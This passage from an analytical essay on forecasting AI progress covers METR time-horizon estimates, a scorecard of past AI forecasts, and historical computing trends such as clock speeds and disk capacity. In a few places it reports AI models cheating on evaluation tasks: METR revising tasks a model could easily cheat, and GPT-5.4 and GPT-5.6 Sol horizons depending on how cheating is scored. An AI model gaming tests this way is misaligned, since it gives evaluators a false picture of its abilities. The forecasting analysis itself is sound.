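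Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the suite's 37 benchmarks, compared with four for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A logistic curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a 50% time horizon of 2.5 hours, but the interval ran from 13 minutes to beyond the range of the suite. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of 500 questions each, with human completion times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes.

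They also varied the number of imaginary benchmarks. The table shows the results when the shortest one takes two hours. It gives the median across resampled versions of the data, which differs from the estimate based on the original data.

| Imaginary benchmarks | Median 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
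| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The interval shrinks from unlimited to half an hour, but Astra answered no additional questions, so all the extra precision comes from the assumption. The number of imaginary benchmarks matters more than their length. With ten of them, lengthening the shortest from 1 hour to 32 hours only doubles the median, from 18 to 36 minutes.

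A commenter objected that the fitted curve does not predict zero scores on the long questions, since adding the zeros changed the estimate. The assumption of zero scores therefore needs other evidence. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model has mastered so many of the tests, and that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, where it scores 31%. It would be surprising if such a model could solve 32-hour problems without writing anything down. This is a good reason to expect low scores, but it doesn't justify adding ten benchmarks instead of three. The researchers chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had mastered.

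Dropping the benchmarks a model has mastered avoids inventing data, but it discards the evidence of progress. Astra's median horizon across the 16 benchmarks that still gave usable individual results was two to three minutes, about the same as the overall estimate for GPT-5.5. Yet Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher.

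The 80% horizon changed much less, from 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks to 90 seconds with ten of them, because the suite has plenty of real questions of about that length. A forecaster can therefore keep using an 80% horizon after the 50% horizon has become too long for the tests to measure, though METR's 80% figures are sensitive to occasional failures on very short tasks.

The researchers finally judged that Astra's 50% horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. *Think Fast*, their earlier study, used data up to April 2026 and gave median forecasts of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. So Astra seems to have passed the first figure more than a year early, and may have reached the second about three years early. The first conclusion is fairly safe, because every median in the table is above 7 minutes, as is the 9.2-minute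 estimate the researchers got by filtering out the mastered benchmarks. How far progress is ahead of the forecast depends on the imaginary data. Some of the apparent gain may also come from a new instruction that the researchers say helped the model answer without written reasoning.

### Ways to extend the range

Writing harder tasks would extend the tests, but the cost doubles each time the horizon doubles. By the calculation above, estimating a model's 16-hour horizon to within a factor of two takes about 90 tasks of that length. If two people complete each task, the timing alone takes 2,880 hours, or $432,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial. But at the 22% success rate in METR's fitted human curve, getting two completions takes about nine attempts. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the total rises to roughly 13,000 hours and $2 million.

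Long tasks also take a long time to prepare, and METR has had to revise or remove many of its existing tasks. In the January update, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and revised another 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026, and the human completion times for these are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Estimating is far cheaper than paying people for weeks of work, but an error that grows with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened METR's existing intervals by 14%. That suite had mostly short tasks, and the effect could be larger where most times are estimates. The update also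 added open-ended tasks, which have a different weakness because people have to judge the answers. In one of them, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Combining benchmarks into a capability index costs much less. A forecaster can convert a model's score on the index into a time horizon, as Ho and colleagues did for GPT-5. The index can keep rising after METR's tasks have become too easy, as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard enough. But the converted horizons are then longer than any METR can measure reliably, so they can't be checked against its measurements. The conversion may also carry over the flaws of both scales. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons inferred from a capability index are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for real research tasks.

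Partial credit helps with tasks that are too hard for current models, but not with tasks they already complete. If every model fails a 200-hour project, a score for completed stages could, unlike a pass-or-fail score, separate a model that gets a tenth of the way from one that gets halfway. Such measurements could replace the imaginary zeros in the Astra estimate. Someone has to define and weight the stages, though, and if the early ones are easier, a model could quickly reach 70% and then stay there for years.

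Forecasters can also look at real work, which has no ceiling. METR's trials with software developers are the most direct example, but they take months and increasingly lose the participants who benefit most from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal records instead. The company estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, and success rates were still low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

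These figures are not based on a fixed set of tasks. In the same report, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If a laboratory had only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the work, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI also made the estimates itself and has an interest in the results.

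Expert judgement can combine evidence that no single test covers. It is more useful when experts record their reasons and give numerical estimates before hearing each other's. METR's investigation of Anthropic is one example, and it took eleven weeks. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR estimated a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

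That range is wider than the statistical interval for benchmark scores alone, 1.5 to 2.8, which is reasonable for a claim about progress in general. It also includes values above and below Anthropic's threshold for extra precautions, which is two years of progress in one year. Outsiders have little information with which to narrow the range because of Anthropic's redactions, and Rodriguez reports that METR admits readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

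### Signs that a fit has stopped being informative

A forecaster who has only the published numbers can start by comparing the horizon with the lengths of the tasks. If few tasks are longer than the horizon, the estimate depends much more on the curve's assumed shape. An upper limit many times larger than the estimate, or no upper limit at all, is another warning. In the Astra analysis without imaginary benchmarks, the median of the resampled results was almost three times the original estimate. The researchers also had to discard 6.6% of the resampled versions because the success rates were too flat to fit a curve. With the ten imaginary benchmarks, they discarded one in 10,000.

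Some of the remaining failures may be due to flaws in the tests. METR reviewed failed attempts by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's horizon by 28%, while leaving out the doubtful tasks raised the composite agent's horizon by more than half. METR warns that this check is biased because it examined only failures, and a faulty task can also let a model pass when it should fail. But the larger effect on the composite suggests that broken tasks matter more as models fail fewer of the sound ones.

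The most useful check is to reanalyse the same results in several defensible ways. METR observed in March 2026 that its estimates were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as the suite saturated. For example, the curve-fitting mistake it had just corrected had affected estimates for recent models more than those for earlier ones. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon estimate, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks, so that readers can see whether the time a task takes humans still predicts how difficult it is for models.

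How much disagreement is acceptable depends on the forecast. A forecast for the next year can tolerate a difference of a fifth of a doubling between two reasonable analyses. But GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon changes by at least 4.6 doublings depending on how cheating is scored, which is about 20 months of growth at 130.8 days per doubling. A forecaster who starts from that model can't tell whether a milestone 12 months further along the trend is still ahead, and a more precise growth rate won't resolve this.

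## How extrapolated AI forecasts have turned out

METR's November 2025 ceiling can now be compared with the models that followed. It was a mechanical forecast, meaning anyone who applies the same rule to the same data gets the same answer. Many other forecasts of AI progress rest on human judgement, even when they start from a trend line. The two kinds can fail for different reasons, so it helps to distinguish them before counting errors.

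### METR's ceiling for April 2026

METR estimated the longest 50% time horizon that OpenAI's models could plausibly reach within six months if the trend held. It resampled its data many times, at random and with repeats allowed. From each sample, it calculated a growth rate for OpenAI's past models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then projected growth from that horizon, starting 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI could have been using a similarly capable model internally by then. The 97.5th percentile of these projections, which only one in 40 exceeded, was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, and it used 20 hours in its risk assessment.

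METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information that it believes justified the 20-hour ceiling, but outsiders cannot check this.

The projection was less aggressive than it sounds. Going from METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, to 13 hours 25 minutes takes 2.3 doublings, or one about every three months if the 60 days are included. But the upper end of METR's interval was 5 hours 50 minutes, and reaching 13 hours 25 minutes from there takes only 1.2 doublings. Growth at the slower trend of one doubling every seven months would nearly have been enough.

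Later results could at least contradict this forecast. In its earlier report on GPT-5, METR had judged further "incremental" development to be safe, and defined incremental as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Fast progress could never have disproved that claim, because it would not have counted as incremental. METR noticed the circularity and named a period of time instead in the later forecast.

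By the end of April 2026, METR had published horizons for three newer OpenAI models: 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4. The longest, GPT-5.2's, was about half the ceiling. These results are not strictly comparable with the ceiling, because METR had enlarged its suite in the meantime. The new suite raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about 19 and a half hours, or three times GPT-5.2's horizon. If METR had counted GPT-5.4's cheating as success, that model's horizon would reportedly have been about 13 hours, still below both the original and the adjusted ceiling.

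GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. METR (2026) published its evaluation on 26 June, after the forecast period, but by METR's own 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a similar model on 27 April. Of the three horizons METR gave for Sol, only the lowest, 11.3 hours, is below the ceiling. METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research, relying partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to interpret an unclear measurement, but METR's conclusion can't be used as evidence that the trend held, because it partly assumes the trend.

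The record also has gaps. In August, METR still had no published horizon for GPT-5.5, which came between GPT-5.4 and Sol, and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Because METR publishes only estimates it considers reliable, the models most likely to exceed a ceiling are also the most likely to be missing.

Anthropic's models came closer to the ceiling sooner. According to Metavert, METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was above the original ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes two months before April. The correction in March lowered the figure to just under 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, with at least 16 hours, probably did pass the original ceiling, although METR's suite could barely measure a horizon that long.

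The 80% horizon gives a steadier comparison because METR has many more tasks of the relevant length. METR expected 80% horizons to be about four times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes, and none of the three OpenAI models reached one hour.

Anthropic's results don't refute METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI, but they are evidence against treating it as a ceiling for the whole industry. A growth rate fitted to one developer's models doesn't account for the chance that a rival improves faster, and for many decisions the rival's progress matters just as much. The ceiling held for OpenAI, but one such result doesn't show that METR set it correctly. If the true chance of exceeding it had been one in five instead of one in 40, it would still have had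 a four in five chance of holding.

METR's conclusion about the milestone was less likely to be wrong than its numerical forecast. In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and in October it estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic was twofold, far below tenfold. The conclusion held despite progress at a company that the forecast had not covered, because METR thought the milestone required abilities well beyond a 20-hour horizon.

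### Curves and people on the same benchmarks

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark results for January 2026 using their two-step method, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating. At about the same time, the AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, asked people to forecast scores for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The two sets of forecasts have three benchmarks in common, so the method's predictions can be compared with the respondents' on those benchmarks.

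The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the model starts with, and 1 matches human experts. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

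| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Curve | Median of the survey | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

The trend extrapolation and the crowd forecast had nearly the same errors. Both were six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. Many respondents were presumably extending the same trends as the researchers, so the agreement between the two forecasts was not independent confirmation, though it would have looked like it in advance.

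The crowd's forecast for RE-Bench was much more accurate. Pimpale and colleagues had results for only eight models and warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models. Some survey respondents expected such models to do well on RE-Bench and adjusted their forecasts accordingly. The actual figure of 1.13 is slightly uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

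Pimpale and colleagues forecast that a model would score 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model reached that score by the end of 2025, about a year early but within the interval. The range was correct but of little use for planning, because it spanned almost eight years and would have contained most outcomes that anyone seriously expected. It also left much more room for delay than for an early arrival, and the result came near the early end.

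Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' reasons for their answers. On Cybench, some had said only that the tasks were hard and had not extended the trend. Others had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were competing for high scores and that scores usually climb fast on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and was puzzled that they had failed. It counted every problem that any model it tested had ever solved, and the total was 87%, slightly below the median forecast for a single model.

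On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey's median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. Most of that advantage comes from Cybench and OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast missed by 7 points, only slightly less than the 9 points for a forecast of no change.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting total of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting total, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given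 about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in the year.

But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high, which also happened. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with basic training. Wrongly ruling out this kind of risk would be dangerous, and respondents had no long series of measurements to extrapolate from.

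Respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this later forecast lower benchmark scores but were about as accurate overall, so the results don't show which group is right about the longer term.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra finished third in the survey. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue, which is the opposite of the usual warning about AI forecasts.

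On 14 January 2026, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case the faster recent pace was real.

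Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. If the best model's time horizon had grown steadily from five hours to Cotra's median forecast, it would have been about seven hours by then, but METR measured 12 hours. In a February post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons on METR's kind of task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which would require them to double about every three and a half months.

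Her forecast rose by two doublings in response to a measurement less than one doubling above the expected path. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 easily included seven hours, so the measurement alone would not have justified such a large revision. She said she didn't take the exact number literally, and she gave more weight to how the model did on the hardest tasks. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She also cited the web browser and C compiler that agents had written.

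It may be hard to tell which forecast was closer. Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours makes the lowest fifth of Cotra's January distribution unlikely, but it can't distinguish 24 hours from 100. Cotra expected METR to struggle to build tasks that could make that distinction.

Her forecast for the full automation of AI research barely changed. In January, she gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her that this was rather high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. The expected horizon had increased fourfold, but this did little more than restore her confidence in the 10% figure, because she still doubted the models' research judgement. However, she wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that she could extend to say full automation would not happen soon.

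### Contests about mathematics

Earlier forecasters made much larger errors, especially about mathematics. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best result on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%, a level they had expected around 2025. Their MMLU forecast was closer, at 57% compared with a result of about 68%.

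In late 2021, the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They disagreed about whether AI progress would be smooth, as Christiano expected, or come in jumps. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favours Yudkowsky, but he had given it only about twice the probability that Christiano did, and one event that both thought unlikely can't settle their disagreement.

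In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win the same medal. The median date was 2030 among subject experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other kinds of question. *Vox* reported in 2025 that the forecasters "were all wrong" (*A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*).

These failures overlap. Christiano, Yudkowsky and the tournament's participants all underestimated AI's chance of winning the same medal, and the MATH result came from earlier progress in the same field. Counting each as separate evidence would exaggerate how often people underestimate AI.

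The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, called LEAP, and most of its questions concern later years. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had reported answers about slow, moderate and rapid progress as the probabilities of those scenarios, when it had asked people which scenario would match reality best. The institute agreed to correct this. The commenter also suspected that the answers weren't probabilities at all. If so, scoring them as probabilities would produce a meaningless result.

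### AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, with predictions about companies as well as AI models. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compares these predictions with what happened. It estimates that progress was 0.66 times the predicted pace measured against one predicted trajectory and 1.04 times measured against another. The difference is small over a few months, but if the ratios stayed the same, an event two years away in the scenario would take about three years at the lower ratio and slightly less than two at the higher.

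OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The speed-up of AI research was also smaller than predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. As with the survey's revenue question, the forecasters had misjudged the situation at the time of the forecast as well as the rate of change.

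### The scorecard

The table gives the size of each error in the forecast's own units. Where a range is missing, the comparison uses a single value.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction and range | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2025 | Curve | OpenAI's horizon at most 13 h 25 min by April 2026 (97.5th percentile) | 6 h 34 min for the best published result | None, unless Sol counts |
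| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | Curve | Horizon levels off at 3 to 4 hours | 12 hours | At least three times too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | Curve | SWE-bench Verified at 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| The same | Curve | Cybench at 66% in January 2026 | 82% | 16 points too low |
| The same | Curve | RE-Bench score of 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | By the end of 2025 | About a year too late |
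| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Judgement | MATH at 13% by June 2022 | 50% | Almost 40 points too low |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Judgement | 8% and at least 16% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Both thought it unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Judgement | Olympiad gold in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 | 5 and 10 years too late |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | Judgement | Four benchmark scores for the end of 2025 | See above | 10 points on average |
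| The same | Judgement | Revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Almost half too low |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Judgement and curves | Pace of progress in 2025 | 0.66 to 1.04 times as fast | Up to a third too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Judgement and a curve | Horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (15 to 40) | At least 16 hours by May | Open, but probably too low |

More of the forecasts were too slow than too fast, and the slow ones missed by more. Several of the forecasts that were too fast concern effects on people and companies, such as public concern, OpenAI's valuation and the speed-up of research. Revenue is the big exception. Slow forecasts are the more dangerous kind for anyone who wants to rule out a milestone, because the milestone may arrive sooner than predicted.

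The forecasts for 2025 give little support for moving every forecast earlier to correct for this. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and almost exact on FrontierMath, so a uniform correction would have made some better and others worse.

### Errors at longer range

The table can't show how errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, because the longer-range forecasts also used different methods and covered different questions. Testing this properly would mean applying one method from many starting dates and over many lengths of time, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. Pimpale and colleagues had too few models to do this. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, and they say they have little evidence about longer ones. Their method's typical error was 9.5 points in those hindcasts and about 12 points on the two percentage scores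 they forecast almost a year ahead.

An error in the growth rate has little effect on a six-month forecast but compounds over several years. METR's ceiling could therefore have held even if the growth rate behind it were too inaccurate to be useful for dating a milestone in 2029.

### Which benchmarks get forecasts

People tend to ask for forecasts of benchmarks on which models are already improving. Scores on all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rose during 2025, so a person who always predicted a large rise would have looked skilled. Few organisers would include a benchmark on which models had made no progress for three years, where a forecaster who predicted a sudden jump would usually be wrong. Farmer and Lafond's sample was similarly selective because they left out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen.

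Choosing popular benchmarks adds a second bias. Pimpale and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks with easily verified solutions because this allowed comparisons with other work. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often presents its SWE-bench Verified result first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise that score. Progress on such a test may be easier to predict than progress on skills that no company is trying to measure, and most hard-to-test milestones depend on such skills.

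Choosing the questions before the results are known removes part of the problem. The organisers of the 2025 survey repeated it for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists revenue, public opinion and the speed-up of AI research alongside the benchmarks. The results will show whether forecasters have become better at predicting effects that no benchmark measures.

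## The record in computing

Few AI forecasts with known outcomes looked more than a year or two ahead. The computer industry has published forecasts ten or fifteen years ahead since the 1990s, and many of their target dates have passed. Engineers also understand why some of the trends stopped, so we can ask whether a forecaster could have predicted that they would stop.

### Transistors and clock speed

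In 1975, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first single-chip microprocessor, from November 1971. The trade-press article *Looking to the Future* gives 15 billion for Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016. That is 22.6 doublings in about 44 and a half years, or about one every two years. The P100 is an unusually large graphics chip, but halving its count would lengthen the doubling time by only about a month.

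Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, also rose for three decades, from 740 kilohertz to more than 3 gigahertz, but almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

Industry committees had forecast both transistor density and clock speed in *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS. They predicted that high-performance processors would have 28.5 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016. The P100 had 24.6 million, so the forecast was only 16% too high after fifteen years. They also predicted a clock speed of 28.8 GHz for 2016. Intel's fastest desktop chips that year ran at a little over 4 GHz, so that forecast was almost seven times too high.

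The two trends separated because of heat. Lecture slides from the University of Washington, *Dark silicon, Shiny objects, and the uncertain future*, give the power that a chip uses as

capacitance per component × components × activity × frequency × voltage².

Suppose that engineers shrink every transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width. About twice as many fit in the same area, each has 0.7 times the capacitance, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 times its old value, the power used by that area changes by a factor of

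0.7 × 2 × 1.4 × 0.7² ≈ 1.

Under Dennard scaling, which the engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974, voltage falls as transistors shrink, so each generation of chips is faster and no hotter. If the voltage stays the same, power doubles with each generation. The roadmap planned five generations between 2001 and 2016, which at constant voltage would have multiplied the power by about 32.

Voltage stopped falling because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, showed in his slides *ITRS-2001 Overview* that this switching voltage was planned to fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 in 2016, while leakage grew a thousandfold. Chipmakers didn't follow that plan. The 2001 roadmap had a supply voltage of 0.7 volts for 2007, but the 2007 edition had about 1.1 volts, according to slides from the Japanese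 industry association JEITA (2008). Because power depends on the square of the voltage, a chip that otherwise matched the plan would have used about 2.5 times as much power as intended. The National Research Council explained in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) that chips had reached a level of power at which faster clocks no longer made economic sense.

### Whether anyone saw the stall coming

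Until shortly before clock speeds stalled, the record gave little reason to doubt that they would keep rising. Design & Reuse reported in *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) that chipmakers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 roadmap had projected for that year. But Kahng warned in June 2002 that the "speed knob" and the "power knob" were both running out. Clock speed had doubled with each generation of chips both because transistors switched faster and because designers divided the work into shorter steps, and the steps could not get much shorter.

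The 2001 forecast allowed for some slowing. Kahng's slides also include a more pessimistic scenario, with no further design innovation, that reaches 9.6 GHz at a transistor size the roadmap expected around 2014. Even that was more than double the speed of real chips at the time. The 2007 edition started again from 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of about 8% a year, which gives 9.4 GHz for 2016. This was still more than double the actual speed, although the committees made the forecast after the trend had broken.

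Forecasters who knew the obstacles still could not tell which of them would matter. According to the University of Washington slides, people in 1998 expected Moore's law to end within three to five years because of the wavelength of the light used to print chips. Engineers got around that problem but not the voltage problem. A forecaster in 2000 who believed every warning would have correctly predicted that clock speeds would stall, but would also have wrongly expected Moore's law to end.

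The roadmap was also partly a plan. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among its tensions, because its figures told suppliers what to have ready, and the committees published some targets that nobody yet knew how to meet. Missing such a target doesn't prove that the engineers misjudged the odds of reaching it. Brooks, a roboticist, argues that Moore's article itself became a goal for the industry. Shared goals can keep a trend going, but they aren't always enough. Chipmakers wanted faster clocks as well as more transistors, but they couldn't lower the voltage enough to keep raising clock speeds.

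Others used the figures as forecasts. The source note for Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* lists measurements for 1976 to 1999 and roadmap figures for 2001 to 2016. More than a third of the chart's forty-year trend was a projection, and most of the projected increase never happened.

Even for clock speed, a forecast's accuracy depended on which speed was being forecast. A roadmap table presented by Rusu (2001) of Intel gives 2.66 GHz in 2008 for signals that must cross the whole chip. Intel's fastest desktop chips that year ran at a little over 3 GHz, so the forecast was slightly too low. It may have been close for the wrong reason, since the across-chip figure was limited by the time signals take to travel, whereas actual clock speeds stopped rising because of heat.

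Computers continued to get faster after clock speeds stalled. *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results on a standard processor test from 2017 to 2024, and scores kept rising over that period. Forecasts of what computers could do based on clock speed would have been far too high if made from the 2001 roadmap, and too low if made after clock speeds stalled.

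### A disk drive for 2020

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, asked whether any new kind of memory would replace hard disks by 2020. For the comparison, they assumed that disks would keep improving. Press accounts disagree about the projected capacity. The Register (2014) says Mark Kryder, former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, expected more than 40 terabytes on a 2.5-inch drive with two platters, the disks that hold the data. Neowin's *Magnetic-based HDDs still cheapest in 2020* gives more than 14 terabytes, for about $40.

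Such drives held about half a terabyte in 2009 and 2 terabytes in 2020. The forecast was 7 or 20 times too high, depending on which account of it is right. To meet it, capacity would have had to grow by 35% or 49% a year, but it grew by about 13%.

Disk makers had run into a physical limit. As the magnetic grains that store each bit shrink, heat starts to flip them. More stable materials solve that problem but are harder to write on, so the makers planned to warm each spot with a laser during writing. Seagate's 2008 roadmap scheduled this technique for 2009, but in 2016 the company still expected to ship it in 2017. Floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity in 2011, but the slowdown had begun in 2010. By 2014, disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied.

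Kryder and Kim also expected flash memory to reach its limits before 2020, according to Neowin. Flash makers got round those limits by stacking memory cells in layers, and flash replaced disks in most laptops. This gave disk makers less reason to invest in small drives. Kryder and Kim's conclusion about cost was more accurate, because disks were still cheaper than flash per terabyte in 2020. A comparison between two technologies can be correct despite large errors in both forecasts if the gap between the technologies is wide.

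The trend in disk costs was about 30 years old, so Lindy's Law would have given it a 73% chance of lasting another eleven years. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, either miss is about one and a half times the typical error for a forecast based on six years of data. The forecast was badly wrong, but realistic error bars would have shown that a miss this large was quite possible.

### The first exascale supercomputer

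An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard problem. The first machine to pass 10¹² operations a second appeared on the list in June 1997, and the first to pass 10¹⁵ appeared in June 2008. Exascale is a thousand times faster again, so a forecaster in 2008 could have added another eleven years and expected an exascale machine in June 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reached that speed on the June 2022 list. China reportedly had two exascale machines running in 2021 but did not submit them to the list.

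A delay of two or three years on an eleven-year forecast is small compared with the errors for clock speeds and disks. After clock speeds stalled, supercomputer builders could still make progress by using more processors. Later they also added graphics chips, which do more arithmetic for the same energy.

Power was still the main constraint. In 2008, a study group for the US defence research agency DARPA examined whether an exascale machine was possible by 2015 on 20 megawatts. Its most aggressive design needed about 67 megawatts, and it concluded that existing technology would not be enough. Frontier used 21 megawatts. The group was right that 2015 was too early, and its analysis of power explains the delay better than the trend line does. But the group did not estimate when an exascale machine would arrive, so the trend line was the better guide to the date.

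### Chess

Chess is the closest parallel to an AI benchmark, because its rating scale applies to both people and machines. In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. They had no series of ratings to extrapolate from, and their prediction was off by thirty years.

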